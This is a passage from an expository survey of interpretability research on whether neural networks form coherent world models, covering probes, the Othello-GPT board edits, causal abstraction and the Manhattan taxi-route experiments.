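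The language model does better, but mostly at assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or a century, both kinds of representation order the items poorly. Vectors for Wikipedia articles, which unlike word vectors don't confuse places that share a name, closed most of the remaining gap. This matters for fragmentation because a set of country labels with typical coordinates attached would score well on such a probe but couldn't be used as a map to get from one town to the next.

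It is less clear that the geography fails the "learned" condition. Li and colleagues say only that more work would be needed to show that it passes. The prompt "Lyon" contains no co-occurrence statistics, so the network had to extract them from its training text. If X is the prompt, there may be no simple function from X to the coordinates of a place name the probe wasn't trained on, but if X is the statistics of the whole corpus, a simple function gives rough coordinates. Either way, Barenholtz's result is not evidence against a map in the network, though it means the map may be no better than one made by counting words.

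Comparing simple functions on X with simple functions on Z is awkward when one has far more dimensions than the other. Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function, which amounts to the random-weights check that Othello-GPT passed. But this check gets less informative as networks get wider. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) simulated a world with two coordinates and found that a linear probe could already read them almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. This is because, with enough random combinations of the input, some weighted sum of them will come close to nearly any smooth function of the input.

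They also propose running the probe in reverse, to see how much of the activations the state can predict. In a simulated network 1,024 units wide, trained to favour simple readouts, the two coordinates accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. In a random network they accounted for about 20 per cent. Six pretrained vision models scored between these two. A network can score low and still represent the state faithfully, because it may represent the state along a curve or represent many other things as well. But a low score does mean that the accuracy of an ordinary probe is a poor guide to how large a part the state plays in the network.

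The definition's other condition is that the world model be *emergent*, meaning that no equally simple map leads from the output Y back to M. "Emergent" here doesn't refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training. The condition excludes unsurprising cases, such as finding the sentiment of a review in the activations of a network trained to judge it. The town fails this condition too. Each corner has a different pair of exits, so the possible moves identify the corner, and a probe near the output of the stored list would find it there. In Othello, the list of legal moves doesn't determine the colours of many squares, which makes it a much better test case than the town.

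### Improbable and impossible events in language models

A language model's text has no board to check a probe against, but people agree fairly well on what could and couldn't happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for this distinction in activations. They used four categories: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), in which people told all four categories apart even though they rated the likelihood of impossible and inconceivable events about the same, close to zero.

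Lepori and colleagues used a very simple probe. They took pairs of sentences that differed in category, subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a direction in the activations. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction, so guessing would be right half the time. They did this with eleven models of up to 13 billion weights and tested the directions on three further sets of sentences, some of which involved other kinds of impossibility, such as a person about to be born with two wings.

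In models with at least two billion weights, the directions distinguished every pair of categories tested at least as well as the same model's sentence probabilities did. The distinction between improbable and impossible appeared last as model size, layer depth or training time increased. The directions also matched people's uncertainty. For example, 5 per cent of people called cleaning a cloud possible. A simple statistical model estimated the chance of that answer at 9 per cent using the directions from Gemma-2-9B, and at 57 per cent using sentence probabilities.

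*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) had found that, under some conditions, language models' sentence probabilities do worse than chance at distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones. The models give a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than from an explorer, presumably because brakes have more to do with cars. Lepori and colleagues' directions could distinguish the events in pairs built this way. The distinction therefore seems to be emergent in the sense of the definition, at least if the output is taken to be sentence probabilities. One network can also rank the same two events in opposite orders, depending on whether one reads its activations or its output.

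It is harder to say whether the distinction is also learned. Some test pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. An average of static word vectors is identical for both sentences, so word statistics of the kind Barenholtz used can't separate them. But those pairs contrast probable events with inconceivable ones, and a comparison with static vectors would be valuable for improbable and impossible events. Even a direction that perfectly identified impossible events would show only that they are impossible, not why. Baking a cake in a freezer and being born with wings are impossible for unrelated reasons, and a network could identify both using many separate pieces of knowledge that don't form a single model of how things work.

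### Why a good probe can't tell one model from several

Li and colleagues (2025) allow the equation in their definition to hold approximately, since hardly any network computes its task perfectly. The acceptable error depends on the case, and they accept that a probe can still be evidence of a world model if it is far from perfect but much better than chance. A network can therefore meet the definition while also using heuristics, as Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, they could sometimes read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the first one that gave the whole board correctly. Towards the end of the game, this happened often. They suggest that the network may use a simpler rule late in the game that doesn't require the full board, since an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up.

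A low error rate also doesn't rule out contradictions. An error rate of 1.7 per cent per square means about one wrong square per board, and 0.4 per cent means about one for every four boards. Average accuracy doesn't show whether these errors are scattered, and so are noise, or all occur after one kind of opening, which could mean that the network has two partial models that don't fit together.

The definition of a local world model has a similar gap. It only restricts W to a subset and requires the two ways of reaching M to agree there. A researcher who picks the subset after seeing where the probe works can find a local model almost anywhere. Even with a sensible subset, researchers need a separate test to determine whether two local models agree where they overlap.

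A probe can also be completely accurate on a fragmented network. Suppose the patchwork system in the town has one unit that is active at corner D after a trip through B, and another that is active at D after a trip through C. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trip gives both units a high weight for D and identifies the corner correctly every time. But the system offers a non-existent street east of D after one route and not the other. The probe has combined two fragments that the network keeps separate. A probe would be equally accurate on the system with the false map, because D can have its own activations no matter which streets the system connects to it.

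The stateless system's activations are the same after every trip, so no probe could do better than chance. A readable state is therefore evidence that a network has some world model, provided that the probe is simple and the state isn't already in the input or the output. Probes can also detect a coarse model, in which north and south are readable but east and west aren't. They can detect a local model if the researcher scores different parts of the town separately.

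Probes would be more useful for finding fragments if researchers trained them only on trips through B and tested them on trips through C. Such a probe should still recognise D on the correct map but fail on the patchwork, because the unit for D through C was inactive throughout the probe's training. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend this type of test for images, training a probe on scenes in one visual style and testing it on the same layouts in another. The Othello probes were trained and tested on the same kind of game, so their high scores don't show whether the network has one board or several.

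## State that the network uses

A probe can read a state that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose an engineer takes the stored list of routes for the town with four corners and adds one unit for each corner. Each unit is active whenever the traveller is at its corner, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe would then identify the corner every time, but the moves would still come from the list, and removing the new units wouldn't change them.

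Li and colleagues describe the same possibility in general terms in their 2025 definition of a world model. The activations might fall into two parts, and the later layers might read only the part that doesn't contain the world model. This could easily happen by accident, because a large layer has so many possible linear readouts. Researchers have found that in some networks trained on chess, the boards that probes decode mostly play no causal role.

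To find out whether a state is idle, researchers edit it and see whether the output changes. With Othello-GPT, they run the network on a game, edit its activations partway through so that the probe reads a board with one square changed, and then let the network finish. The network will predict the legal moves on the edited board if it uses the board, or those of the original game if the board is idle.

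### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

For their interventions in 2022, Li and colleagues reversed the training of a probe. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the board they wanted. Each step replaces the activations x with

x − α · ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and α sets the size of the step.

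Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 about halfway through the network, and the probe for the next layer showed the original colour again. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer, and after a few repetitions the disc kept its new colour. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and they suggest that the network may partly repair its own computation after an edit. A failed intervention is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use a state, since the researcher may have edited too little.

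Both teams scored their edits the same way. If the edited board has N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The middle column below gives the score for the network's original predictions, compared with the edited board.

| Edit | Errors without intervention | Errors with intervention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
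| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip a disc, using a linear probe | 2.72 | 0.10 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Remove a disc, using a nonlinear probe | 2.73 | 0.11 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Edit a square in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 | Nanda and colleagues |

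Every wrong move counts twice in this score, once for including an illegal move and once for leaving out a legal one. So an average of 0.12 means that the network made a mistake on at most 6% of boards.

The unreachable boards are the more demanding test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so a stored list of games would not include them. The network's moves still followed the edited board at least as closely as they did on ordinary boards. But each unreachable board differs from an ordinary one by only one square, and whether a move is legal depends on a few lines of discs. All of those lines could have appeared in training even if the whole board never did.

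In 2023, Nanda and colleagues made much simpler, linear edits. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for its square to the activations at each layer. They also found a direction for discs that had changed colour on the latest move. Subtracting it for one such disc lowered the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this record of recent changes also affects the predicted moves. This edit worked less well than the others.

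Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random legal moves, the prediction almost always depended on exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, it also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if strong moves depend on the whole position.

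### How much of the output the state determines

Showing that a state has some effect is easier than showing that it explains everything the network does. Li and colleagues (2025) therefore give two causal conditions. As in their earlier definition, f₂ is the part of the network after the cut, g is the probe and M is the simplified world.

A world model is *causally complete* if there is a function φ₂ from M to the output such that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. The network's entire output can then be predicted from the simplified state alone. Li and colleagues think this is possible for networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, but they don't expect anyone to find a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

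The weaker condition concerns only one aspect of the output. Let h be a function that extracts this aspect. The model is causal if φ₂ ∘ g = h ∘ f₂, where φ₂ now predicts only this aspect, and if the aspect varies between inputs. One example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron determines the review's sentiment but not its next character, so the model is causal but incomplete.

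The Othello edits support the weaker condition, because they test which moves the network ranks highest, not the exact probabilities. The top-ranked moves still capture much more of the output than sentiment captures of a review. The condition is easy to meet if the chosen aspect is narrow enough. For example, a network that used its board only for moves in one corner, and simple rules everywhere else, would pass if h covered only that corner. So saying that the network uses its board is incomplete without saying for which outputs.

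### Swapping activations between two runs

Editing a board tests a single proposed state. Researchers can also use the theory of causal abstraction to test a whole proposed algorithm, including its intermediate steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, which also consist of huge numbers of small, interacting variables. A description with fewer variables is an abstraction of such a system if intervening on the description has the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the system.

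*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a circuit with four binary inputs. Its first intermediate variable, B₁, is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and its second, B₂, is 1 if the last two are equal. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. The paper also gives a small neural network that implements the circuit. In the network's first layer, one unit's value is the first input minus the second, and another's is the second minus the first, with negative values set to zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so together they correspond to B₁.

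An *interchange intervention* tests this correspondence by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose the first run has the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. A second run has the inputs 0, 1, 0, 1, so B₁ is 0. The researcher repeats the first run but overwrites the two units for B₁ with their values from the second. According to the circuit, B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so the output should change to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

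The swapped values come from real runs, so the researcher doesn't have to invent activations that the network would never produce. Swaps also test more than outputs do, because a network could give the right answer to all 16 possible inputs without computing B₁ anywhere.

### When the mapping does the work

In larger networks, a variable such as B₁ is rarely confined to its own two units. Researchers therefore map the activations to new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between runs, and map the result back. They usually train the mapping to make the swaps succeed, which creates the same problem as an overly powerful probe.

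Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible mapping is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, with the network only passing on the result. The mapping can identify which runs a mixture of coordinates came from, compute the algorithm's output for that mixture, and convert the mixture into activations that produce this output.

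Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, and reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but under a flexible mapping it matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

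One reply is to allow only linear mappings. For the same Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear mappings, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. A linear mapping also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task too.

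Another reply is to require that the mapping work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on another set. A mapping that described how the model finds the recipient should have worked for the new names too. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. They point out that the problem is older than neural networks. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, and critics argued that almost anything would then count as a computer.

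One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a circuit in which an idle variable can easily be made to look useful. The circuit computes B₁ as before, but it also computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies that answer to the output, so B₁ is idle. We can define a new variable that is 1 whenever B₁ equals the final answer. This variable always has the value that B₂ would have, so we can redescribe the circuit as computing B₁ and B₂ and then comparing them. In this description, changing B₁ while keeping the new variable fixed changes the output, but only because it requires changing the stored answer too.

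Linear mappings have a similar weakness. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the neuron and the direction into one diagonal coordinate. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man shifts the activations along both, so the verb can change from "is" to "are". The model then appears to choose plural verbs for women, although it never does. Sutter and colleagues also report finding such "parasite features" in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

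This objection seems less damaging to the Othello edits. The mappings in both of these papers were trained to produce particular outputs, but the Othello probes were trained only to read the board. That training didn't favour directions that would change the predicted moves, so it would be a strange coincidence if editing along the probes' directions changed the predictions to exactly the legal moves of the edited board. The researchers tuned the strength of the edits and the choice of layers, but that gave them far less freedom than training a mapping does.

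### How Othello-GPT computes the board

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, each of which processes all the moves in parallel. By the time it has computed the board after move 20, too few layers remain to use the result to compute the board after move 21. It has to work out each board more or less afresh from the list of moves.

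Nanda and colleagues found that components in the first layer, called attention heads, gather information about which squares have been played and copy it to the current position in the sequence. Immediately after this step, a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads take information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's, which fits the network's labelling of discs as "mine" and "yours".

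The colours are harder to work out, because a disc can change colour many times. In the summer of 2024, a group of researchers tried to reverse-engineer how the network does this and found what they called a bag of heuristics. When someone has played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, since a move on A4 may well have captured the discs next to it, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine". The network then takes more layers to reach the correct colours, as other rules outweigh the mistaken one. Across many games, the probability that a probe assigned to a given colour rose and fell from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

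The step from board to legal moves also looked piecemeal. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, neurons tied to a single move detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

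The evidence that these neurons matter is weaker than the evidence that they match the patterns. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 per cent on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by about 15 per cent, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suggested that they even out the probabilities, since moves in the training games were random, with every legal move equally likely. Their best guess was that the network has only a collection of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

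### Computing, representing and using a state

Fragmentation can arise when a network computes a state, represents it, or uses it. In the town with four corners, the patchwork system offers a non-existent street east of D after trips through C. This error could arise at any of the three stages.

The system might use different rules to track trips through B and trips through C. This computation would be fragmented, but harmless as long as both sets of rules led to the same representation of D. The system might instead represent D in two ways, depending on the route, and attach different streets to each representation. Or it might have a single representation of D but use it for only some outputs, while a separate rule adds the street east whenever the trip began by going south.

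Swapping activations could help to tell these last two cases apart. A researcher would record the activations during a trip through C and copy only the part that represents the corner into a trip through B. Copying all the activations would reproduce the output of the trip through C. Both trips end at D, so on the correct map the swap would change nothing. If the non-existent street appears after the swap, the fault is in how the system represents the corner. If it doesn't, the system probably adds the street in some other way.

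In Othello-GPT, the computation is the most clearly fragmented of the three, but the representation looks much more unified. A probe can read each square's colour from a single direction in nearly all games, and adding that direction changes the network's moves as expected. However, these results are averages over many positions, and the probes become less accurate towards the end of the game.

The evidence that the network uses its board representation is mixed. Late in the game, the legal moves can often be read at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that this still happened when they looked only at the squares that make each move legal, so the network may have a shortcut that bypasses the board. Yet editing the board representation at that stage of the game still changed the moves correctly. The network may have several circuits for finding legal moves, or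 its early layers may make a rough guess that later layers correct using the board. In the second case the shortcut would be harmless, because the board would determine the output whenever the two disagreed.

Two networks can have the same output but very different internal organisation. The clearest evidence is in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose which pictures to breed from. Others were trained in the ordinary way to copy the same pictures. Changing a single weight in the evolved skull network could open and close the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the trained copy tended to distort the picture in ways that corresponded to no part of a face. The researchers call the trained network's organisation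 "fractured", because it splits one concept into unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because it mixes up things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same problem, but experiments on networks this small can't establish that.

### One board from many rules

When a network computes a correct board using many local rules, it is debatable whether it has a fragmented world model or a single model implemented piecemeal.

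The network's world model looks fragmented because the network seems to have no general knowledge of what a capture is. Its rule about A4 doesn't cover A5, where the same thing can happen one row further down. If the rules of Othello changed slightly, someone would have to correct many separate rules in the network, as with the stored list of routes. Each of these rules is also unreliable on its own. The network gets the right board because enough of them agree, and it may fail in rare positions where too few apply. Othello-GPT, with about 25 million weights, occasionally makes an illegal move, which a short computer program would never do.

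The argument for calling these rules one model is that they all contribute to the same board. They often conflict, but the network resolves most of the conflicts before it chooses a move, whereas fragments would stay unreconciled. In addition, any program can look like a mass of local rules when a machine runs it in parallel. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that checks each square for legal moves. The processor runs a long series of small checks, and only their order shows that they came from a loop. If the checks all happen at once, as they do in a layer of a neural network, that order is lost, and someone who looked only at the individual checks might conclude that there had never been an algorithm.

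The second view seems better for Othello-GPT, at least in positions where the board comes out right. A board model can be coherent even if many separate rules compute it, just as a map can be coherent even if several surveyors each measured part of the town. But the argument about parallel programs works only if the local rules follow a common pattern, as they do in a program, where the check for each row is a copy of the same check. Researchers could test this by comparing the network's rules for different rows. If a rule for the fourth row has an exact counterpart in every other row, one short description generates all of them and could reasonably be called the network's algorithm. If the rules differ from row to row in ways the game doesn't explain, they are closer to a bag of heuristics.

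The network's rare mistakes would also be informative. Scattered mistakes would suggest that the rules sometimes don't combine to give the right answer. If the mistakes cluster in one kind of position and fit a consistent but wrong board, part of the network may have a partial model that the rest doesn't correct. The study that found the bag of heuristics left these mistakes for later work. It also noted that Othello-GPT seems far too large for its task, which leaves it plenty of room for separate rules. A smaller network might have to reuse the same rule for many squares.

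## Equal treatment of different routes to the same state

Researchers can also look for contradictions using only the moves a network predicts. In the town with four corners, the trips east-south and south-east both end at corner D, so a network that predicts different next moves after each must be wrong about at least one of them. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues developed a set of scores based on this idea and applied them to taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles.

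### States and what can follow them

The scores apply to any domain that forms a finite automaton. An automaton also has a starting state, a finite set of inputs, such as compass directions, and a function δ that gives the next state for a given state and input. Vafa and colleagues add a "reject" state. Every illegal move leads to it, and no move leads out of it. In the town, δ(A, east) = B, while δ(A, north) is the reject state. A sequence of moves is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

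The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives a way to define states without naming them. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. If histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, a finite automaton can describe the domain, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. For any two of its states, therefore, at least one continuation is valid from one but not the other.

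In the town, one move is enough to separate two corners, because each corner has a different pair of exits. In the version of Connect Four where players fill the whole grid, separating two states can take many more moves. The state is the number of disks in each of the seven columns. Suppose the grid is a thousand rows high, and compare an empty board with one that has a single disk in the first column. The shortest continuation that separates them is a thousand disks in the first column, which fit on the empty board but not on the other. Even on a much smaller grid, Vafa and colleagues found two boards that a four-move continuation can separate, although about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are valid on both.

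This is why the stateless system, which always allows all seven columns, predicts single moves so well. Each column can hold between 0 and 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. But a network that is almost always right about the next move may still be far from recovering the automaton. Testing whether a network distinguishes two states requires continuations long enough that some are legal from one state but not the other.

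### Compression and distinction

The scores compare what a network accepts after two histories, s₁ and s₂. In most of the experiments, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. The network's *boundary* between s₁ and s₂ is the set of continuations that it accepts after s₁ but rejects after s₂, with the rejection coming only at the last move. The true boundary is defined the same way, with "legal" in place of "accepted".

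Two ratios measure how well the boundaries match:

precision = |B ∩ T| / |B|

recall = |B* ∩ N| / |B*|

Here B is the network's boundary and B* is the true one. T contains all continuations that are legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂, and N contains all those that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of differences found by the network that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it finds.

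The *compression* score uses pairs of histories that end in the same state. There are no real differences, so precision is 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 if it contains any continuation. The *distinction* scores use pairs that end in different states, and both precision and recall apply. All the scores are averages over many pairs.

The table shows scores for the five systems of the four-corner town, with continuations limited to one move. The compression column compares the history south-east with the history east-south. The distinction columns are averages over all ordered pairs of different corners, where half the trips to D go through B and half through C. Precision counts as 0 if a system finds no difference where there is one.

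| System | Compression at D | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored list of routes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patchwork | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| False map | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stateless system | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The compression score only counts continuations that the system accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. The patchwork fails because it accepts east after south-east and rejects it after east-south, but it would pass if the two histories were compared in the opposite order. The false map passes in either order because it offers the non-existent street after both histories. It loses points on distinction instead. For example, it offers a street east from both C and D, when that street is the only thing C has that D lacks.

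A system with no state at all would score higher on compression than the patchwork. The same can happen with real networks early in training, so compression is informative only alongside distinction or some other measure of accuracy. The stored list gets a perfect score on every measure because the scores depend only on outputs.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of turns in eight compass directions, and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

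They generated three sets of routes and trained a separate network on each. The first set contained the shortest path for each ride. The second imitated traffic by taking the shortest path in each of 50 versions of the map with randomly lengthened streets. The third contained random walks of up to 100 turns, with the endpoint of each walk as its destination.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
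|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top-ranked next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
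| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

All three networks score very well by the usual measures. The first found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination. Their compression scores are much worse. For each state tested, the researchers generated two random routes of equal length that ended there. They then had the network generate 30 complete continuations after one route. The pair failed if the network rejected any move in those continuations after the other route.

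In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a randomly chosen legal one as it generated a route. The probability of replacement was the same at each step, and the destination always remained reachable within 100 moves. Routes in the shortest-path training set average about 38 turns, so if the test routes were similar, a detour rate of 1 per cent would affect only about a third of them. Yet the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, so almost every route with a detour must have failed. The share was similar, at 66 per cent, when the replacement was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. This is a mild way of deliberately provoking errors, which researchers have also tried with chess networks.

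### Legal turns that a good driver never makes

One might object that the shortest-path network's training data could not teach it what the test measures. A driver who knows Manhattan perfectly and always takes the shortest route never turns away from the destination. A network that imitates this driver perfectly will give such turns a probability near zero, although they are legal. The turns are then scored as rejected, so the network's distinction recall can be low even if it has a complete map. Detours also produce histories unlike any in its training data.

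This objection doesn't explain the compression score. The rest of a shortest path depends only on the driver's current location and destination, so a perfect imitator would continue two routes to the same intersection in the same way if they had the same destination. The researchers also tried to make the test fair by using only histories that the network accepted.

The objection is stronger for the network trained on noisy shortest paths. In its training data, the turns so far contain information about that trip's traffic. If a taxi has gone out of its way to avoid Broadway, Broadway is probably slow, and it makes sense to keep avoiding it. Two routes to the same intersection can therefore justify different predictions, and some of the network's failures at compression may be correct inferences about traffic. A finite automaton whose state includes only the intersection and the destination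 cannot represent these inferences.

The random-walk network is a fairer test of the scores because random walks include unwise turns. The compression test fixes the number of turns so far, so the current intersection and the destination determine how likely each next turn is. A perfect predictor would score 1 on this test, and the network scored 0.50.

### The map that the routes imply

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They had the network generate routes for 6,400 random origin-destination pairs, one route per pair. An algorithm then tried to fit all the routes onto one map. It keeps the real intersections and uses a real street whenever a turn allows it. When a turn is illegal, it adds a new street to an intersection within half a mile, choosing the one that allows the most of the turns that follow. No intersection may have more than four exits, or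 two exits in the same direction.

The map for the random-walk network has streets that are labelled north-west but run east, and streets that would have to pass over others on flyovers. The algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes on the map at all.

The researchers tested whether the network had the right map and only made occasional mistakes in writing out directions. They changed the direction of one turn in some correct routes, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. From these routes, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one than the map it had produced from the network's routes. They concluded that the network's errors reflect an incoherent map.

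But the control rules out only one kind of error. When the researchers changed a turn, the rest of the route still followed the real streets, so the algorithm could usually account for the change by inventing one short street. If a network misidentifies the intersection the trip has reached, its later turns may all be right for some other place. The algorithm places the trip where the directions have taken it, so it may have to invent several streets to account for that one mistake. In the town, a traveller with a perfect map who mistakes D for A would try to go east, and the algorithm would draw a street east from D.

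### A nearly correct map with poor compression

Several other results for the random-walk network are also hard to reconcile with an absurd map. The network distinguished states almost perfectly, and it still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were replaced and 74 per cent when three quarters were. It scored 100 per cent on compression when continuations were limited to a single move. So the network offers the same next turns at an intersection whichever route led there, and differences appear only in later turns.

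Part of the explanation is that the compression score is strict. The network fails if it produces a single contradiction across thirty continuations of 40 turns each, or 1,200 turns in all. If contradictions were scattered at random, one in about 1,700 turns would lower the score to 0.50.

The threshold also has a large effect. If a network gives a turn a probability of 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after another, it has treated the two almost identically, but the pair fails. In a smaller run, Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold for the random-walk network:

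| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts so much that it begins to resemble the stateless system. No threshold gives a perfect result on all three scores, so the researchers conclude that the network is incoherent at every setting. That is true by a strict standard, but the third row describes a far more coherent network than the first, and the theory does not specify which threshold is right.

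Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the same network's activations and came to a different conclusion. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection, then identified the current intersection on new trips by finding the nearest average. This was right at least nine times out of ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent a different intersection. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. They also trained a probe for each compass direction to predict where a turn would lead. The probes were right 89 per cent of the time, even at intersections left out of their training. These results are good evidence that the network has a largely correct map and uses at least its record of the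 current position.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network failed on 94 of them, but the activations indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. In another experiment, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Over the same range, the rate of illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

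So a low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that the network treats the two routes as ending in different places, because the error can arise later. Suppose a system adds the non-existent street east of D on every trip through the town that began by going south. The routes east-west and south-north both return to A, and the system gives the correct exits from A after either one. But it accepts the continuation east, south, east, which ends on the non-existent street, only after south-north. It therefore fails compression at A because of an error at D.

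The network's errors on long trips seem to come from interference between its representations of intersections. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in its activations, and these directions lie mostly in a space of 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. When a trip has lasted a long time and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens. Other intersections then interfere, and the network may predict a turn that would be legal at one of them. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the states in ordinary rides. In a rerun of the test behind the reconstructed map, they made up 5.4 per cent of the states but accounted for 57 per cent of the failures.

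This network seems to have a single map that it sometimes uses at the wrong place, rather than a fragmented world model. Its errors do depend on an identifiable condition, as those of a fragmented system should. But a fragment should also be coherent, and the interfering activity changes a good deal from one visit to the next, so it doesn't look like a second map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports their explanation but leaves a good deal unexplained. The probes for streets were also wrong on about one turn in ten, so some of the map itself may be missing or faulty.

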